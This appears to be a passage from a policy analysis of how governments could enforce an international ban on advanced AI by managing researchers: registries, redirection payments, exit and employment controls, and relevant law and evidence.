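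Remote work makes evasion easier. Scher and colleagues describe a company in one country that hires someone in another to operate chips in a third. Their draft makes each government responsible for stopping its part of this arrangement, but the employee's own government might see only an ordinary software contract. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice projects with many researchers and chips, but not necessarily small projects.

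Out-of-date entries would also cause false alarms, because someone who has left their recorded employer for another job looks just like someone who has gone into hiding. Suppose a fifth of registered people change jobs every year. If officials updated each entry annually, about 10 per cent of entries would be wrong at a typical moment. Updating them every 90 days, as the book's version requires for chip clusters, would reduce this to about 2.5 per cent, or some 7,400 people on a list of 300,000. These errors alone could produce more false alarms than the 1 per cent assumed above.

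A stolen registry could help another country build the project the ban was meant to prevent. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had taken background-check records on about 21.5 million people from its personnel office. A registry of AI researchers would be smaller, but its use would be more obvious. Foreign recruiters can already find thousands of names in the reports that AI companies publish about their models, so they would gain less from the names than from learning who had lost a job, who was angry about the ban, and what each person had told interviewers about their work.

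The agency could limit the damage by collecting less. It needs to know roughly what kind of restricted research a person did and where they work now, but it does not need a description of the methods. It could also store interview notes separately from names, though this would make them slower to use.

### Surveillance and free inquiry

Even a registry that worked perfectly would put people who had broken no law under observation. Many would be on it for research that was legal when they did it, and others for research that is still legal but close to the limits. Some would change subject to avoid the attention, so science would lose permitted work as well as forbidden work. A doctoral student might well choose medical imaging over a topic that brought an annual interview.

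The law is also unsettled on how far a government may control ideas that private citizens develop themselves. Under American law, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person had no access to government files. In 1979 the US government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The Supreme Court might have decided whether this doctrine violates freedom of speech, but the government dropped the case. A ban on publishing some AI research would raise the question again for a much larger field.

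Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse several parts of their draft, including the tracking of researchers, but argue that the alternative carries far more authoritarian risk. Without an agreement, they expect a private company to build superintelligence with little public oversight. If its developers kept control of it, perhaps one to ten people would hold unrivalled economic and military power. They add that governments already conduct surveillance, inspect nuclear facilities and restrict nuclear publications. In their view, narrow legal powers, multilateral control and transparency could reduce the risk of abuse.

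Their comparison is reasonable for someone who expects superintelligence soon and thinks the agreement would stop it. Someone who doubts either point would be accepting a definite loss of privacy to avoid an uncertain danger. The reply also defends the agreement as a whole, which works mostly by controlling chips, so the case for a registry depends on what it adds to those controls. Registering former frontier staff would probably add a good deal, while registering hundreds of thousands of ML practitioners would probably add very little. Pointing to existing surveillance is also a weak argument, since many people object to that surveillance.

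South Korean constitutional law sets a stricter test for a registry. *경제안보 관련 법률들의 헌법적 근거와 한계* explains that a law restricting a basic right must have a legitimate purpose, use suitable means, do no more harm than necessary, and bring a public benefit that outweighs the private loss. A registry of 300,000 people would probably fail by doing more harm than necessary, because officials could inspect laboratories and chips instead. A list of tens of thousands has a much better chance of passing, provided that nobody can use it for other purposes.

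Article IX does not yet provide that protection. It allows a researcher's own government to guard against misconduct by foreign interviewers, but does not protect the researcher from misconduct by that government. It sets no time limit on monitoring and gives people no right to see or challenge their entries on the list. These safeguards would be fairly easy to add during negotiations, but much harder to obtain once several governments were used to having the list.

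## Paying researchers to do other work

An ISTC grant of about $190 a month mattered to a Russian physicist in the mid-1990s, but it would mean almost nothing to frontier AI staff, who are among the best-paid employees in the world. A government that wants to steer them into permitted work has to decide how much, if any, of their old income to replace and what it can offer besides money.

### What frontier staff earn

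Anthropic's 5,300 employees cost it more than $1.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *人均月烧10万美元，Anthropic员工成本曝光* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家 on the company's amended prospectus. Kabir puts this at $107,000 per employee per month, or nearly $1.3 million a year. Share awards made up $1.1 billion of the total. The rest, which covers salaries, bonuses, benefits and payroll taxes, comes to roughly $450,000 per employee a year.

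OpenAI's British subsidiary spends even more per head. In 2025 it spent £258 million on an average of 110 staff, or about £2.3 million each, up from £1.1 million a year earlier (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*). IT之家's *OpenAI伦敦分部去年人均薪酬超230万英镑，堪比英超球星* (2026) attributes £87 million of the 2025 total to salaries and £168 million to shares, and puts the average package at 58 times the median for full-time British workers.

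| Person | Average per year | Part in shares |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-level Russian researcher, mid-1990s | about $1,200 | none |
| Senior weapons scientist, ISTC pay for half a year's work | about $2,300 | none |
| Anthropic employee, at the rate for July to September 2026 | nearly $1.3 million | about 65% |
| OpenAI employee in Britain, 2025 | £2.3 million (about $3.1 million) | about 65% |

The two company figures cover all employees. OpenAI's London office also employs sales, marketing and government affairs staff, and researchers receive the highest pay, so many researchers there probably earn more than the average. But a few very large pay packages can raise the average well above the median.

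Headline offers are a worse guide than Anthropic's average cost per employee. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered some people packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars over several years. A package of $200 million over four years would come to $50 million a year, nearly 40 times Anthropic's average. Ordinary ML practitioners cost far less. If one costs an employer $200,000 a year, which would be generous in most countries, an Anthropic employee costs more than six times as much.

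An AI ban would shrink this gap. About two-thirds of the pay is in shares, whose value depends heavily on investors expecting better models. Once those models were illegal, a redirection programme would only have to compete with a displaced researcher's realistic alternative, a good job in software or science. A secret state project could offer more, but it would have to outbid a comfortable legal salary, whereas in 1992 it would have had to outbid almost nothing. Some frontier staff have also already sold enough shares that money from either the programme or a secret project wouldn't matter much to them.

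### Ways to pay them

The ISTC's method of paying scientists a supplement for part of their time would suit university researchers best. They would keep their salaries but need a new subject, and a grant could support them for the year or two it takes to learn one. A supplement would do little for researchers whose employer had closed their whole team, because they would have no salary to add it to.

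Those people would need full-time work, which a government could create at public laboratories. The government could then choose the subject and see what they did all week, as the ISTC never could. Pay would be the main difficulty. Few governments could offer even the $450,000 that Anthropic spends per person, excluding shares, and a laboratory that did so would struggle to explain it to its existing staff.

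Subsidising private jobs would leave employers to decide what work was useful. The American programme that tried this for weapons scientists claimed to have created many jobs that GAO could not confirm. A bigger problem with AI researchers is that companies would hire many of them without a subsidy. If a government paid $50,000 for each displaced researcher a company hired, and companies would have hired four in five of them anyway, each additional job would cost $250,000. The subsidy makes more sense for people with fewer possible employers, such as engineers who improve the manufacture of AI chips.

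One-off compensation for lost shares would address researchers' largest loss. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's share awards were running at about $830,000 per employee a year. A government might have no legal duty to replace lost shares, but people who feel robbed are more likely to fight the ban or listen to a foreign recruiter. Compensation also raises serious objections, because the money would go to people who are already rich, for shares whose price partly reflected research that the ban forbids, and outside investors would demand the same treatment.

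A lump sum would also give the recipient no reason to obey the law afterwards. Instalments would work better because the government could stop paying anyone who did restricted research. AI companies release share awards gradually for much the same reason. A payment equal to one year's average award, spread over five years, would come to about $166,000 a year.

Some AI companies already pay people not to work for competitors. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had used non-compete agreements of up to a year for some of its British staff, who stayed on the payroll during that time. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, generally does not enforce non-competes against employees. A year's delay is valuable to a company because its rivals' methods will have advanced by then, making the researcher's knowledge less useful to them. Methods would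 advance more slowly under an AI ban, so a government would have to pay researchers for longer. Paying them not to work for six months could still help immediately after a ban, while officials worked out which projects were legal.

Scher and colleagues also cite Project Overcast, a secret programme that hired German rocket engineers to work for the United States after the Second World War, as an example of controlling researchers by paying them well to act in the state's interest. But the United States wanted rockets, so the engineers kept working on them. A government that treated frontier AI staff the same way would be hiring them to do restricted research.

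A government could also decide not to have a programme. Scher and colleagues expect most researchers to want to be "law-abiding, gainfully employed citizens", and many companies want people who can write good software and handle large amounts of data. This option is cheap and avoids paying the wrong people. Its weakness is that thousands of people would be looking for work just as the ban hurt technology companies and financial markets.

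Ordinary unemployment support and quick official answers about which work is legal would probably be enough for most displaced people. Special payments are easier to justify for the few thousand with frontier experience, particularly those who still have no suitable job when a paid pause ends.

### Where they could go

The permitted work differs in how much restricted skill it would keep in practice.

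| Destination | Reason to choose it | Restricted skill kept in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Verifying the ban | Inspectors need people who understand large training runs | A lot |
| Safety research | Governments could end the ban only if it succeeds | A lot, if it involves training models |
| Application-specific AI | Employers already want it | Some, and more for large models |
| Other sciences and software | It offers the most jobs | Little |

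Verification has many unsolved problems. Inspectors would need to tell whether a data centre is training a new model or running an existing one. With the methods of 2025, training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a model does, so slower cables between chips could prevent training while still allowing existing models to run. Inspectors might also rerun some of a data centre's declared work and compare the results. Another project is to build monitoring into the chips so that inspectors can work remotely. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop a version that could resist a capable government, and they hope that adding it to existing chips would take one or two years.

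People who have carried out large training runs know what one looks like and how somebody might disguise it, so they could help verify a ban. However, a ban might displace 10,000 to 20,000 people, and verification could employ only some of them. The US nuclear regulator stations two inspectors at each commercial power plant. At that rate, 1,000 monitored data centres would need 2,000 resident inspectors, many of whom could be technicians rather than researchers. Inspectors would also learn where the monitoring was weakest, so a disaffected former inspector could be an especially useful recruit for a secret project.

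Safety research most deserves public money, since MIRI's draft would postpone superintelligence until developers know how to control it. But a method for making a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it more capable. Studying how existing models work internally is less likely to advance capabilities than training new ones, although a good explanation of why one model outperforms another could still help someone build a better one.

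Application-specific AI could employ many more people. Besides medicine and climate modelling, the draft encourages work in materials science and industrial automation. A small model that predicts when a factory machine will fail has little to do with superintelligence. But developers of a very large protein model must coordinate thousands of chips and recover from failures during training, much as they would for a chatbot. Ordinary software jobs avoid this overlap, but they may be the least appealing to people who used to work on frontier AI.

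### The people already there

Brilliant newcomers can harm the people who already work in these fields. Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, studied the effects of 336 Soviet mathematicians moving to the United States after 1992, using data on 29,392 mathematicians who had worked mainly in America. Because the Soviet state had restricted contact with the West for decades, Soviet and American mathematicians specialised in different fields. Some Americans therefore faced many new competitors and others hardly any.

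Borjas and Doran measured how closely each American's earlier papers matched the Soviet pattern across fields. Then they compared each person's output before and after 1992, allowing for experience and for general changes from year to year. The effect they wanted was the last term in this equation, which applies only from 1992:

papers in a year = the person's usual output + year effect + experience effect + θ × overlap

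With overlap measured as a correlation, θ was −0.13. This means that a mathematician whose work matched the Soviet pattern perfectly published 0.13 fewer papers a year than one whose work was uncorrelated with it, or 2.2 fewer over the 17 years from 1992 to 2008. That loss is about a third of the 6.8 papers the average American mathematician published in that time. Among the most productive Americans, however, the correlation was never above about 0.6, which implies a loss of at most about 1.3 papers.

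The newcomers numbered only about 1 per cent of the American group, which makes the effect seem large, but they were exceptional mathematicians who each published 20 more papers than the average American in the same period. In the ten fields most typical of Soviet mathematics, their share of papers published in the United States rose from almost nothing to about 12 per cent. Americans whose work overlapped most with Soviet mathematics also wrote fewer highly cited papers, changed jobs more often and were more likely to stop publishing. Young mathematicians suffered most, and the losses were at least as large after 2000 as in the 1990s. The newcomers' papers roughly replaced those that the Americans no longer wrote.

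Universities had not created enough new jobs. Harvard's president and the head of its mathematics department asked 54 foundations for money to help Soviet mathematicians settle into American mathematics, and all of them refused. Federal funding for university mathematics fell slightly in real terms during the 1990s.

*Which Peers Matter?* (Borjas and Doran, 2014) uses a simple model that shows why funding matters. If the number of researchers in a field grows by a proportion m, their ideas raise everyone's productivity by φm, where φ measures how strongly ideas spread. If the number of posts and the amount of equipment stay the same, crowding lowers productivity by sm, where s is the share of output that depends on those resources. The net effect is (φ − s)m. If resources grow as fast as the number of researchers, there is no crowding loss and productivity rises by φm.

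Suppose φ is 0.1, s is 0.4 and a field grows by 20 per cent. Each researcher's productivity falls by about 6 per cent if resources are fixed, but rises by 2 per cent if resources also grow by 20 per cent. A redirection programme should therefore pay for additional posts rather than help former frontier staff compete for existing ones.

Verification and AI safety are small fields, so a few hundred people from the frontier companies could have a large effect on them. Junior researchers would be the most vulnerable, as in mathematics. Drug companies and software firms can open new teams more easily than a mathematics department can add professors, so losses at those companies would probably be smaller. Collaboration may also help, since American mathematicians who wrote papers with the newcomers did not see the fall in highly cited work, although those who found such partners may have been unusual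 in other ways.

The 2014 paper also covers the mathematicians who stayed in the former Soviet Union. When another 10 per cent of the people in their field emigrated, they published about 7 per cent more, presumably because they had less competition. But the output of mathematicians with the very best collaborators fell by 8 per cent for every 10 per cent of those collaborators who left. If AI research works similarly, hiring one leading researcher away from a secret project could slow several others, while hiring an average member might make little difference.

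### How payments could backfire

An AI programme with a single pay scale could easily pay the wrong people, as the American programme that GAO audited did. A public salary of $250,000 would be a steep pay cut for most frontier researchers but a pay rise for many other ML practitioners, so the people the government least needed to reach would be the most eager to apply. The government would do better to invite specific people, identified from company records, than to advertise for applicants.

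The rules would also need an early cut-off date. Anthropic's staff grew fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026. If governments spent a year negotiating a ban and promised compensation to everyone employed on the day it began, companies could hire thousands more people during that year, and some would take the job partly for the payout. Counting only experience from before the negotiations would prevent people from joining for that reason, though those hired later who had useful knowledge would still need monitoring.

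Permitted work that resembles restricted research can preserve skills that a government would rather see fade. Reviewers at the ISTC could tell a laser for finding gas leaks from a weapon, but the distinction may be harder to draw in AI, where code that trains a protein model on thousands of chips might need only modest changes to train a general-purpose model. The programme could favour projects that use existing models or small training runs, but the researchers it most wants to attract would find that work duller. The government probably has to accept the risk in verification work, because it needs the skills there.

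Public money can also train new specialists, as it may have done at some weapons institutes. A former AI company with a subsidised research team could hire new researchers, who would learn from people with frontier experience. Funders could limit this by paying individuals instead of companies, or by refusing to fund trainees on projects close to restricted research. Verification would need an exception, since its first experts will eventually retire and need replacements.

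Paying people according to how likely they seemed to defect would create the most awkward incentive. A researcher could then earn more by answering a foreign recruiter and showing officials the offer. Colleagues who heard about it would have reason to seek offers of their own. The programme should base payments on past work, publish the scale and refuse to match foreign bids. It would occasionally lose someone whom a higher payment might have kept, but it would not encourage everyone else to threaten to leave.

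### Motives other than money

Avrorin's point that specialists need interesting work as well as money probably applies even more to people who already have plenty of money. Some researchers enjoy testing ideas on enormous computers, and no legal job could fully replace that. But they could still take on the difficult work of outwitting clever opponents in verification, or work on a famous unsolved problem in safety research. A programme could also give them status at fairly low cost through prizes, senior titles and the freedom to publish permitted work. Some frontier company reports list hundreds of contributors, so a researcher might value leading a small public project more than being one of those names.

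Beliefs about the ban may matter more than either. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, in which 38 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. This suggests that a ban would have some sympathisers in the field, but the question was about danger, and a researcher can fear superintelligence and still think a ban would be unworkable or would favour those who cheat. The respondents were also not a sample of frontier staff, who have chosen to build the technology. A government could learn more by asking frontier staff in confidence whether they would support a halt and what work they would accept under one.

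Some of the people building frontier AI already say it is dangerous. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent. Elon Musk has indicated that he takes part in the race because it would happen without him. Anyone who sincerely holds that view would lose their main reason for continuing if a ban stopped everyone else, and might comply without payment. They would need to believe that everyone else had really stopped, so good inspections could persuade them more than a larger grant would. IT之家 reported that one of OpenAI's safety leaders left in October 2026, saying that AI companies were not nearly careful enough. That is only one person, and in a safety role, but it shows that high pay does not keep everybody.

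Researchers who think the ban is wrong are harder to win over. Some believe better AI would cure diseases and may see a payment to stop as a bribe. A larger offer could confirm that suspicion. Under MIRI's draft, researchers can ask the international technical body to clarify or change the definition of restricted research. If the body answered promptly and sometimes agreed with them, opponents of the ban would have a reason to argue their case openly instead of continuing their work in secret.

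## Restricting travel, emigration and foreign employment

Some researchers would refuse any job a government offered them and look for a country where they could continue their old work. A government could try to stop them by restricting their movement. In 2026 China began doing this to leading AI staff at private companies. It wants to protect its technology in a race with the United States, so it wants these people to keep building more capable models at home. A government enforcing an AI ban would want them to stop this work in every country.

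### China's controls in 2026

China has published two of the four measures below. Evidence for the other two comes from Bloomberg reports that relied on anonymous sources.

| Date in 2026 | Measure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| May (reported) | Leading AI staff at private companies need approval to travel abroad | Anonymous sources |
| 1 July (in force) | Investors may not use staff postings abroad to transfer banned technology | Published rules |
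| 15 September (in force) | Ministries may bar people who break technology-export rules from leaving | Published rules |
| September (reported) | Some relatives of AI and chip executives also need approval | Anonymous sources |

The approval requirement covers people who do advanced AI work at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). Some private-sector engineers already had to report foreign trips but did not always need permission, as heise online's *China expands travel restrictions for AI talent* notes. *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) reports that the restrictions reach founders, researchers and executives, but that it is not known whether officials choose them by seniority or by role.

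The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* also reports that some researchers have had to hand their passports to their employers. This is less certain, because the other accounts of Bloomberg's May report mention only travel approvals.

In September Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some executives needed permission even for short trips. Officials plan to add more people to the list over time, according to a summary by the Ukrainian site Internetua (2026). Newtalk (2026), a Taiwanese news site, says that this is not a blanket ban and that it is unclear whether every restricted person's family faces the same rule.

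The clearest case involving named people is Manus, an AI company that began in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore. Despite the move, Chinese officials stopped its chief executive, Xiao Hong, and its chief scientist, Ji Yichao, from leaving China while they reviewed Meta's $2 billion purchase of the company.

The published rules are narrower than the reported practice. Article 13 of the *Regulations of the State Council on Foreign Investment* (published in English by Xinhua) forbids investors to transfer prohibited technology by sending technical staff abroad, giving guidance across borders or arranging training. Transfers of restricted technology need permission. An engineer can still take a foreign posting that involves no controlled technology. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, advise AI companies to check whether their overseas teams can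 access model parameters or research systems in China.

Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026) announced on 31 July that Premier Li Qiang had signed the exit rules. Article 4 lets ministries bar citizens from leaving the country if they have violated export-control or technology-trade rules in a way that may endanger "national industrial security or technological security", as translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026). The article sets no maximum length for this ban, although it limits bans for some other offences to three years. Article 6 entitles the person to written reasons and information about how to challenge the decision, unless giving them could affect national security, an exception officials could easily apply to an AI researcher.

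Specialists read Article 4 differently. Song and Guan (2026), also at Han Kun, write that officials can stop a person under it only if that person has broken a rule, and that an occupation or employer alone is not enough. CISTEC (2026), a Japanese trade-control body, thinks the article gives officials a clear basis for stopping people who may threaten national security, even if they have not broken a specific export rule. The wording favours Song and Guan, since it starts from a violation. But an older exit law already lets ministries stop anyone they believe may endanger national security, so the narrower reading would give researchers little protection. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist quoted in *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (The New Indian Express, 2026), warned that the authorities could define security vaguely and change the definition easily.

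Song and Guan also write that the exit rules do not create a general system of exit approval. An engineer who has broken no law therefore cannot look up the reported requirement in those rules or check whether it applies to a spouse. A government enforcing an AI ban would do better to publish its criteria so that people know which limits they have to obey.

### Whether the controls have changed anything

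Nobody appears to have measured the effect of the 2026 controls, and the best figures cover the years before them. Carnegie China, a research centre, found that the share of top AI researchers working in China rose from 27.1 per cent in 2022 to 40.6 per cent in 2025, while the American share fell from 46.4 to 34.2 per cent, according to The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*. The Chinese share was already growing by about 4.5 percentage points a year before the new controls, so a further rise in 2026 may not be due to them.

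Direct movement of AI researchers between China and the United States still favoured the United States. In 2025, 30 Chinese AI researchers were working there for every one researcher who had gone the other way, according to Prokerala's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026). The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that China had introduced a visa for scientists and offered large research grants over the previous two years. The ratio is based on researchers who published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, so it may miss people at companies that publish little.

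The controls could also encourage people to leave earlier in their careers, before officials consider them important. Bloomberg and heise online both raised this possibility, but neither gave data. Suppose that 2 per cent of young researchers emigrate each year, so that about 18 per cent have left after ten years. A control that stopped all departures after the fourth year would reduce this to about 8 per cent. But if fear of the control raised the early departure rate to 5 per cent a year, about 18.5 per cent would leave in the first four years. The country would lose about as many people as it would without the control, though they would take less experience with them.

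China would count those early departures as a failure. Similar departures would matter less under an AI ban, because few people that junior would have seen the results of large training runs. The negotiations before a ban would be a more dangerous period, because senior staff would know controls were coming and could still leave freely.

In *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), Li, a researcher at RSIS in Singapore, suggests that elite researchers may still have the contacts and money to move, while students and mid-career engineers become less mobile. Li writes that "what stops moving is the tacit layer" in that case. This prediction concerns visas and export controls as well as exit limits. Supporters of an AI ban might welcome the loss of this shared skill in restricted research, but the same barriers would also slow cooperation on safety and medicine.

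### From licences to confiscated passports

The mildest restriction lets people travel but requires them to get a licence before sharing certain technology with foreigners. Under US export rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export, called a "deemed export", to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. A conversation or a look at a technical drawing can count as a release, so an employer may need a licence before a foreign engineer joins a project. The rules exempt permanent residents, refugees, published information and most university research intended for publication. China's Export Control Law (2020) similarly covers citizens who supply controlled items, including technical data, to foreign people or organisations.

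These licences suit rivalry between countries better than they suit an AI ban. A better way to train a general-purpose model is as dangerous when a compatriot learns it as when a foreigner does, and someone who wanted to develop it secretly would not apply for a licence. A ban could still treat teaching as a transfer, but it would have to judge recipients by what they planned to do, and nationality would be a poor guide to that.

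A stricter tool limits whom a person may work for. In October 2022 the US government began requiring American citizens, permanent residents and companies to get a licence before supporting the development or production of advanced chips at plants in China. The rule applies wherever the American is, even if the work involves no American equipment. Engineers already doing this work had to stop unless they got a licence. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip machinery, told its American staff to stop serving customers in China while it assessed the rule.

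This looks like the best model for an AI ban because it prohibits only a specific kind of work. A former OpenAI researcher could move to Dubai to develop medical software, but would commit an offence by joining a laboratory there that did restricted research. The prohibition would be hard to enforce if the local government refused to cooperate, because the researcher's own government could do little except seize assets at home and wait for the researcher to visit. Someone with a second nationality might also escape the prohibition by giving up the first.

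Contracts can impose some of these restrictions without a criminal law. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* suggests cooling-off periods, repayment clauses and reporting after employment for strategically important people trained or supported with public money. Participants in a redirection programme could accept such terms in exchange for their grants, but the terms would not bind frontier staff who declined a grant.

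A travel notice requirement is easy to add to a registry. People would tell the agency before a long trip but would not need its consent. Officials might spot five former colleagues going to the same country, but someone planning to defect could call the trip a holiday. The requirement would therefore work best alongside employment limits, as a reason for officials to ask questions and remind people of the law.

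The Soviet Union required exit permits for foreign travel and denied them to many people who had worked with secrets. Russia's 1996 law is narrower. It allows a ban on leaving for up to five years after a person last had access to the most sensitive secrets, if their employment contract provided for it. A commission may extend this to ten years in total. These limits make the ISTC's record harder to interpret, because some of the scientists it paid could not have left freely anyway.

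Two useful features of the Russian law are that the person agrees to the restriction beforehand and that it expires. AI researchers have agreed to no such restriction, and most of what they know has never been a state secret. The time limit would also be hard to choose, because a ban would make their knowledge go out of date more slowly and officials would want to keep extending the restriction.

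Taking someone's passport is the least selective of these restrictions, since it blocks travel to a parent's funeral as well as to a job at a secret laboratory. If an employer holds the passport informally, as The Next Web describes, there may be no official decision to appeal. Confiscation also doesn't stop someone who has a second passport. In 1981 the US Supreme Court allowed the government to revoke the passport of Philip Agee, a former CIA officer who was exposing the agency's agents abroad. The government was responding to Agee's actions, which are a much stronger reason to revoke a passport than a person's knowledge.

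Foreign staff would complicate any of the stronger controls. Many people at American AI companies are citizens of other countries, including China, and stopping them from going home would start a diplomatic dispute. If their home country had joined the ban, it could apply the same employment limits when they returned. Otherwise, letting them stay and work legally would probably be safer than sending them home when their visas expired.

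### Bringing experts in

Governments have also recruited experts to keep their expertise from rivals. After the Second World War, Operation Paperclip brought more than 1,600 German scientists, engineers and technicians to the United States, partly to deny their skills to the Soviet Union. This had limited success, as Soviet forces took more than 2,000 German specialists east in a single operation in October 1946, many against their will. The American program also raised a moral problem, because officials played down some recruits' Nazi pasts to get them admitted.

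The US Soviet Scientists Immigration Act of 1992 offered up to 750 visas to scientists with skills useful for advanced weapons, without requiring the job offer that such immigrants normally needed. Even if all the visas had gone to Russians, they could have covered only 4 to 8 per cent of Russia's core weapons researchers and technicians, based on the ISTC's estimate of their number.

Former Soviet military researchers who reached the United States still needed work. In *U.S. Could Benefit Greatly From Aiding Ex-Soviet Scientists*, Eisner described some who were ready to accept entry-level jobs, and argued that employing them would help prevent the spread of weapons at modest cost. A visa programme for AI researchers would also need to be linked to a redirection programme, since an unemployed specialist can receive offers from anywhere.

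Attracting researchers has some advantages over exit controls. It works even when their own government will not cooperate, and it doesn't hold anyone in a country they want to leave. The Quincy Institute argues that the United States has been exceptionally good at attracting foreign students and keeping many through their most productive years, and that overly broad restrictions would waste this strength. Damien Ma of Carnegie China, whom Nusca quotes, thinks "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talent.

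Visa offers appeal to some researchers more than others. Hsiao (2026), in *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline*, reports that a Hoover Institution and Stanford study found that China now produces researchers on frontier models who have never trained, worked or published abroad. These people have fewer foreign friends, and perhaps weaker English, so a visa might not tempt them. If the United States offered visas to China's best AI researchers during a joint ban, Chinese officials might also reasonably suspect it of staffing a secret project. The host country would have to show inspectors what the newcomers were doing.

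Exit permits would undermine the asylum that MIRI's draft promises to whistleblowers. A government running a secret project would want to keep researchers who knew about it at home, and a permit system would give it a legal way to do so. Extending the system to relatives, as China reportedly has, would make this worse, because the government could use the family of a whistleblower who escaped as leverage. An agreement that relies on whistleblowers should therefore discourage its members from building permit systems, or at least let inspectors examine permit refusals.

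### Work that crosses borders without the worker

Travel restrictions can keep an engineer in the country, but the engineer can still connect to computers abroad. The Iranian centrifuge technicians needed somebody in the room to notice that they weren't wearing gloves. Much of the equivalent help in AI consists of reading code, looking at graphs of a training run and suggesting changes, which a person can do from another continent. Song and Guan advise companies to consider whether remote access, cloud storage or even a conversation could count as transferring controlled technology.

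Controls on remote work therefore have to target connections and payments. A cloud company could check who uses its chips and record where they connect from. Banks could report large payments from companies under sanctions. These checks would catch careless people more often than skilled ones, who could hide their location and take payment through a friend. Inspectors monitoring a site would find it easier to examine the work on its chips than to trace everyone giving advice about it.

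A secret state project might still want its experts on site. It would probably disconnect its computers from the internet to avoid discovery, and its managers would worry that a remote adviser might reveal its existence. Exit controls would hinder such a project more than they would hinder a loose group of researchers who met only online.

### The right to leave one's country

Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights guarantees everyone the freedom to leave any country, including their own. A state may restrict this freedom only by law and only where necessary for certain purposes, including national security. Any restriction must also be consistent with the treaty's other rights. The United States has ratified the treaty. China signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it.

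The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, explained in 1999 how to apply the exception. A restriction must suit its purpose, be the least intrusive way to achieve it, and be proportionate to the interest it protects. The committee said that stopping people from leaving merely because they hold state secrets would fail this test.

The European Court of Human Rights has ruled against Russia in similar cases. *Bartik v. Russia* (2006) concerned a former employee of a rocket developer who had been refused a passport for foreign travel. *Soltysyak v. Russia* (2011) concerned a retired officer who had served at a space-launch site. The judges observed that the officer could have passed on his secrets in many ways without going abroad. This objection is even stronger for AI researchers because they can work remotely.

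Requiring every former frontier employee to apply for an exit permit would therefore probably break the treaty. An order against one person is much more likely to comply if officials have evidence that the person intends to do restricted research abroad, the order has an end date, and a judge can review it. It also matters that officials give the person their reasons, since people cannot challenge evidence they have never seen. China's national security exception would be a poor model for this.

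Supporters of a ban could reply that ordinary state secrets do not threaten human extinction, so a far greater danger justifies a far greater restriction. That would help show that exit restrictions are proportionate, but officials would still have to explain why employment limits and chip controls were not enough. There is little need to stop anyone at the border if those controls work, and if they fail, researchers could do dangerous work without leaving the country. The case for exit orders is strongest when one foreign government has enough chips but lacks a few specialists whom officials can identify.

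### Where a partial ban would send people

If some countries banned advanced AI and others did not, researchers and investors could move to those without a ban. Research might then continue under a government that cared less about safety, and the countries with the ban would lose their influence over it and the people best able to tell them what was happening. Opponents of a ban often conclude that it would only move the danger elsewhere.

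Scher and colleagues accept part of this. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would need only about six months to catch up during an American pause. Under a ban by the United States and China without enforcement elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably take a couple of years to reach the same point. These estimates are based on existing developers, so an influx of experienced emigrants could shorten these times. Zwetsloot similarly judged in an older study, *China's Approach to Tech Talent*, that American restrictions on Chinese talent would generally fail to reduce technology transfer unless allies cooperated.

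They reply that emigrants would need thousands of chips to do frontier work, and that a coalition led by the two countries could keep chips from them. To test this, the table gives rough estimates of how long different clusters would take to reach the draft's prohibited scale, and to match the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1. It assumes that each Nvidia H100 chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about 40 per cent of its theoretical maximum.

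| Chips | 10^24 operations (the draft's limit) | 4 × 10^24 operations (DeepSeek-R1) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 20 years |
| 100 | 9.5 months | 3.2 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 4 months |

A few emigrants with 16 hidden chips could test ideas but could hardly train a competitive model. With 1,000 chips, they could exceed the limit in a month. Those chips would cost about $31 million at 2025 prices, which many governments and some individuals could afford. The reply therefore depends on denying access to chips, including those already in the country when the ban began. The chips in a single undiscovered warehouse could be enough to train a prohibited model, though matching the frontier models of 2026 would take far more.

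Emigrants could also reduce the number of chips they needed. If their research matched the recent threefold yearly gain in efficiency, after two years they could do with 100 chips what had previously required 900. A small group with limited equipment would probably improve its methods more slowly than the whole industry did. But the potential for such gains is the main reason to care where a few hundred people go, even when the chip controls mostly work.

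Allied pressure would make hosting these researchers less attractive. Scher and colleagues propose offering reluctant countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, with sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, the disruption of dangerous projects for those that refuse. A small state might gain little from a frontier laboratory if hosting it meant losing trade with both the United States and China. Visa bans would be better aimed at officials and investors, because banning everyone in the host state would close the easiest way out for researchers who had changed their minds.

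AI researchers' willingness to move is also uncertain. Far fewer Russian scientists are known to have gone to "rogue" states than Ball and Gerber's survey might have suggested. Many frontier AI staff have money, families and comfortable lives where they are. But they could go to a richer and freer country than Iran, and some would see themselves as escaping a mistaken law.

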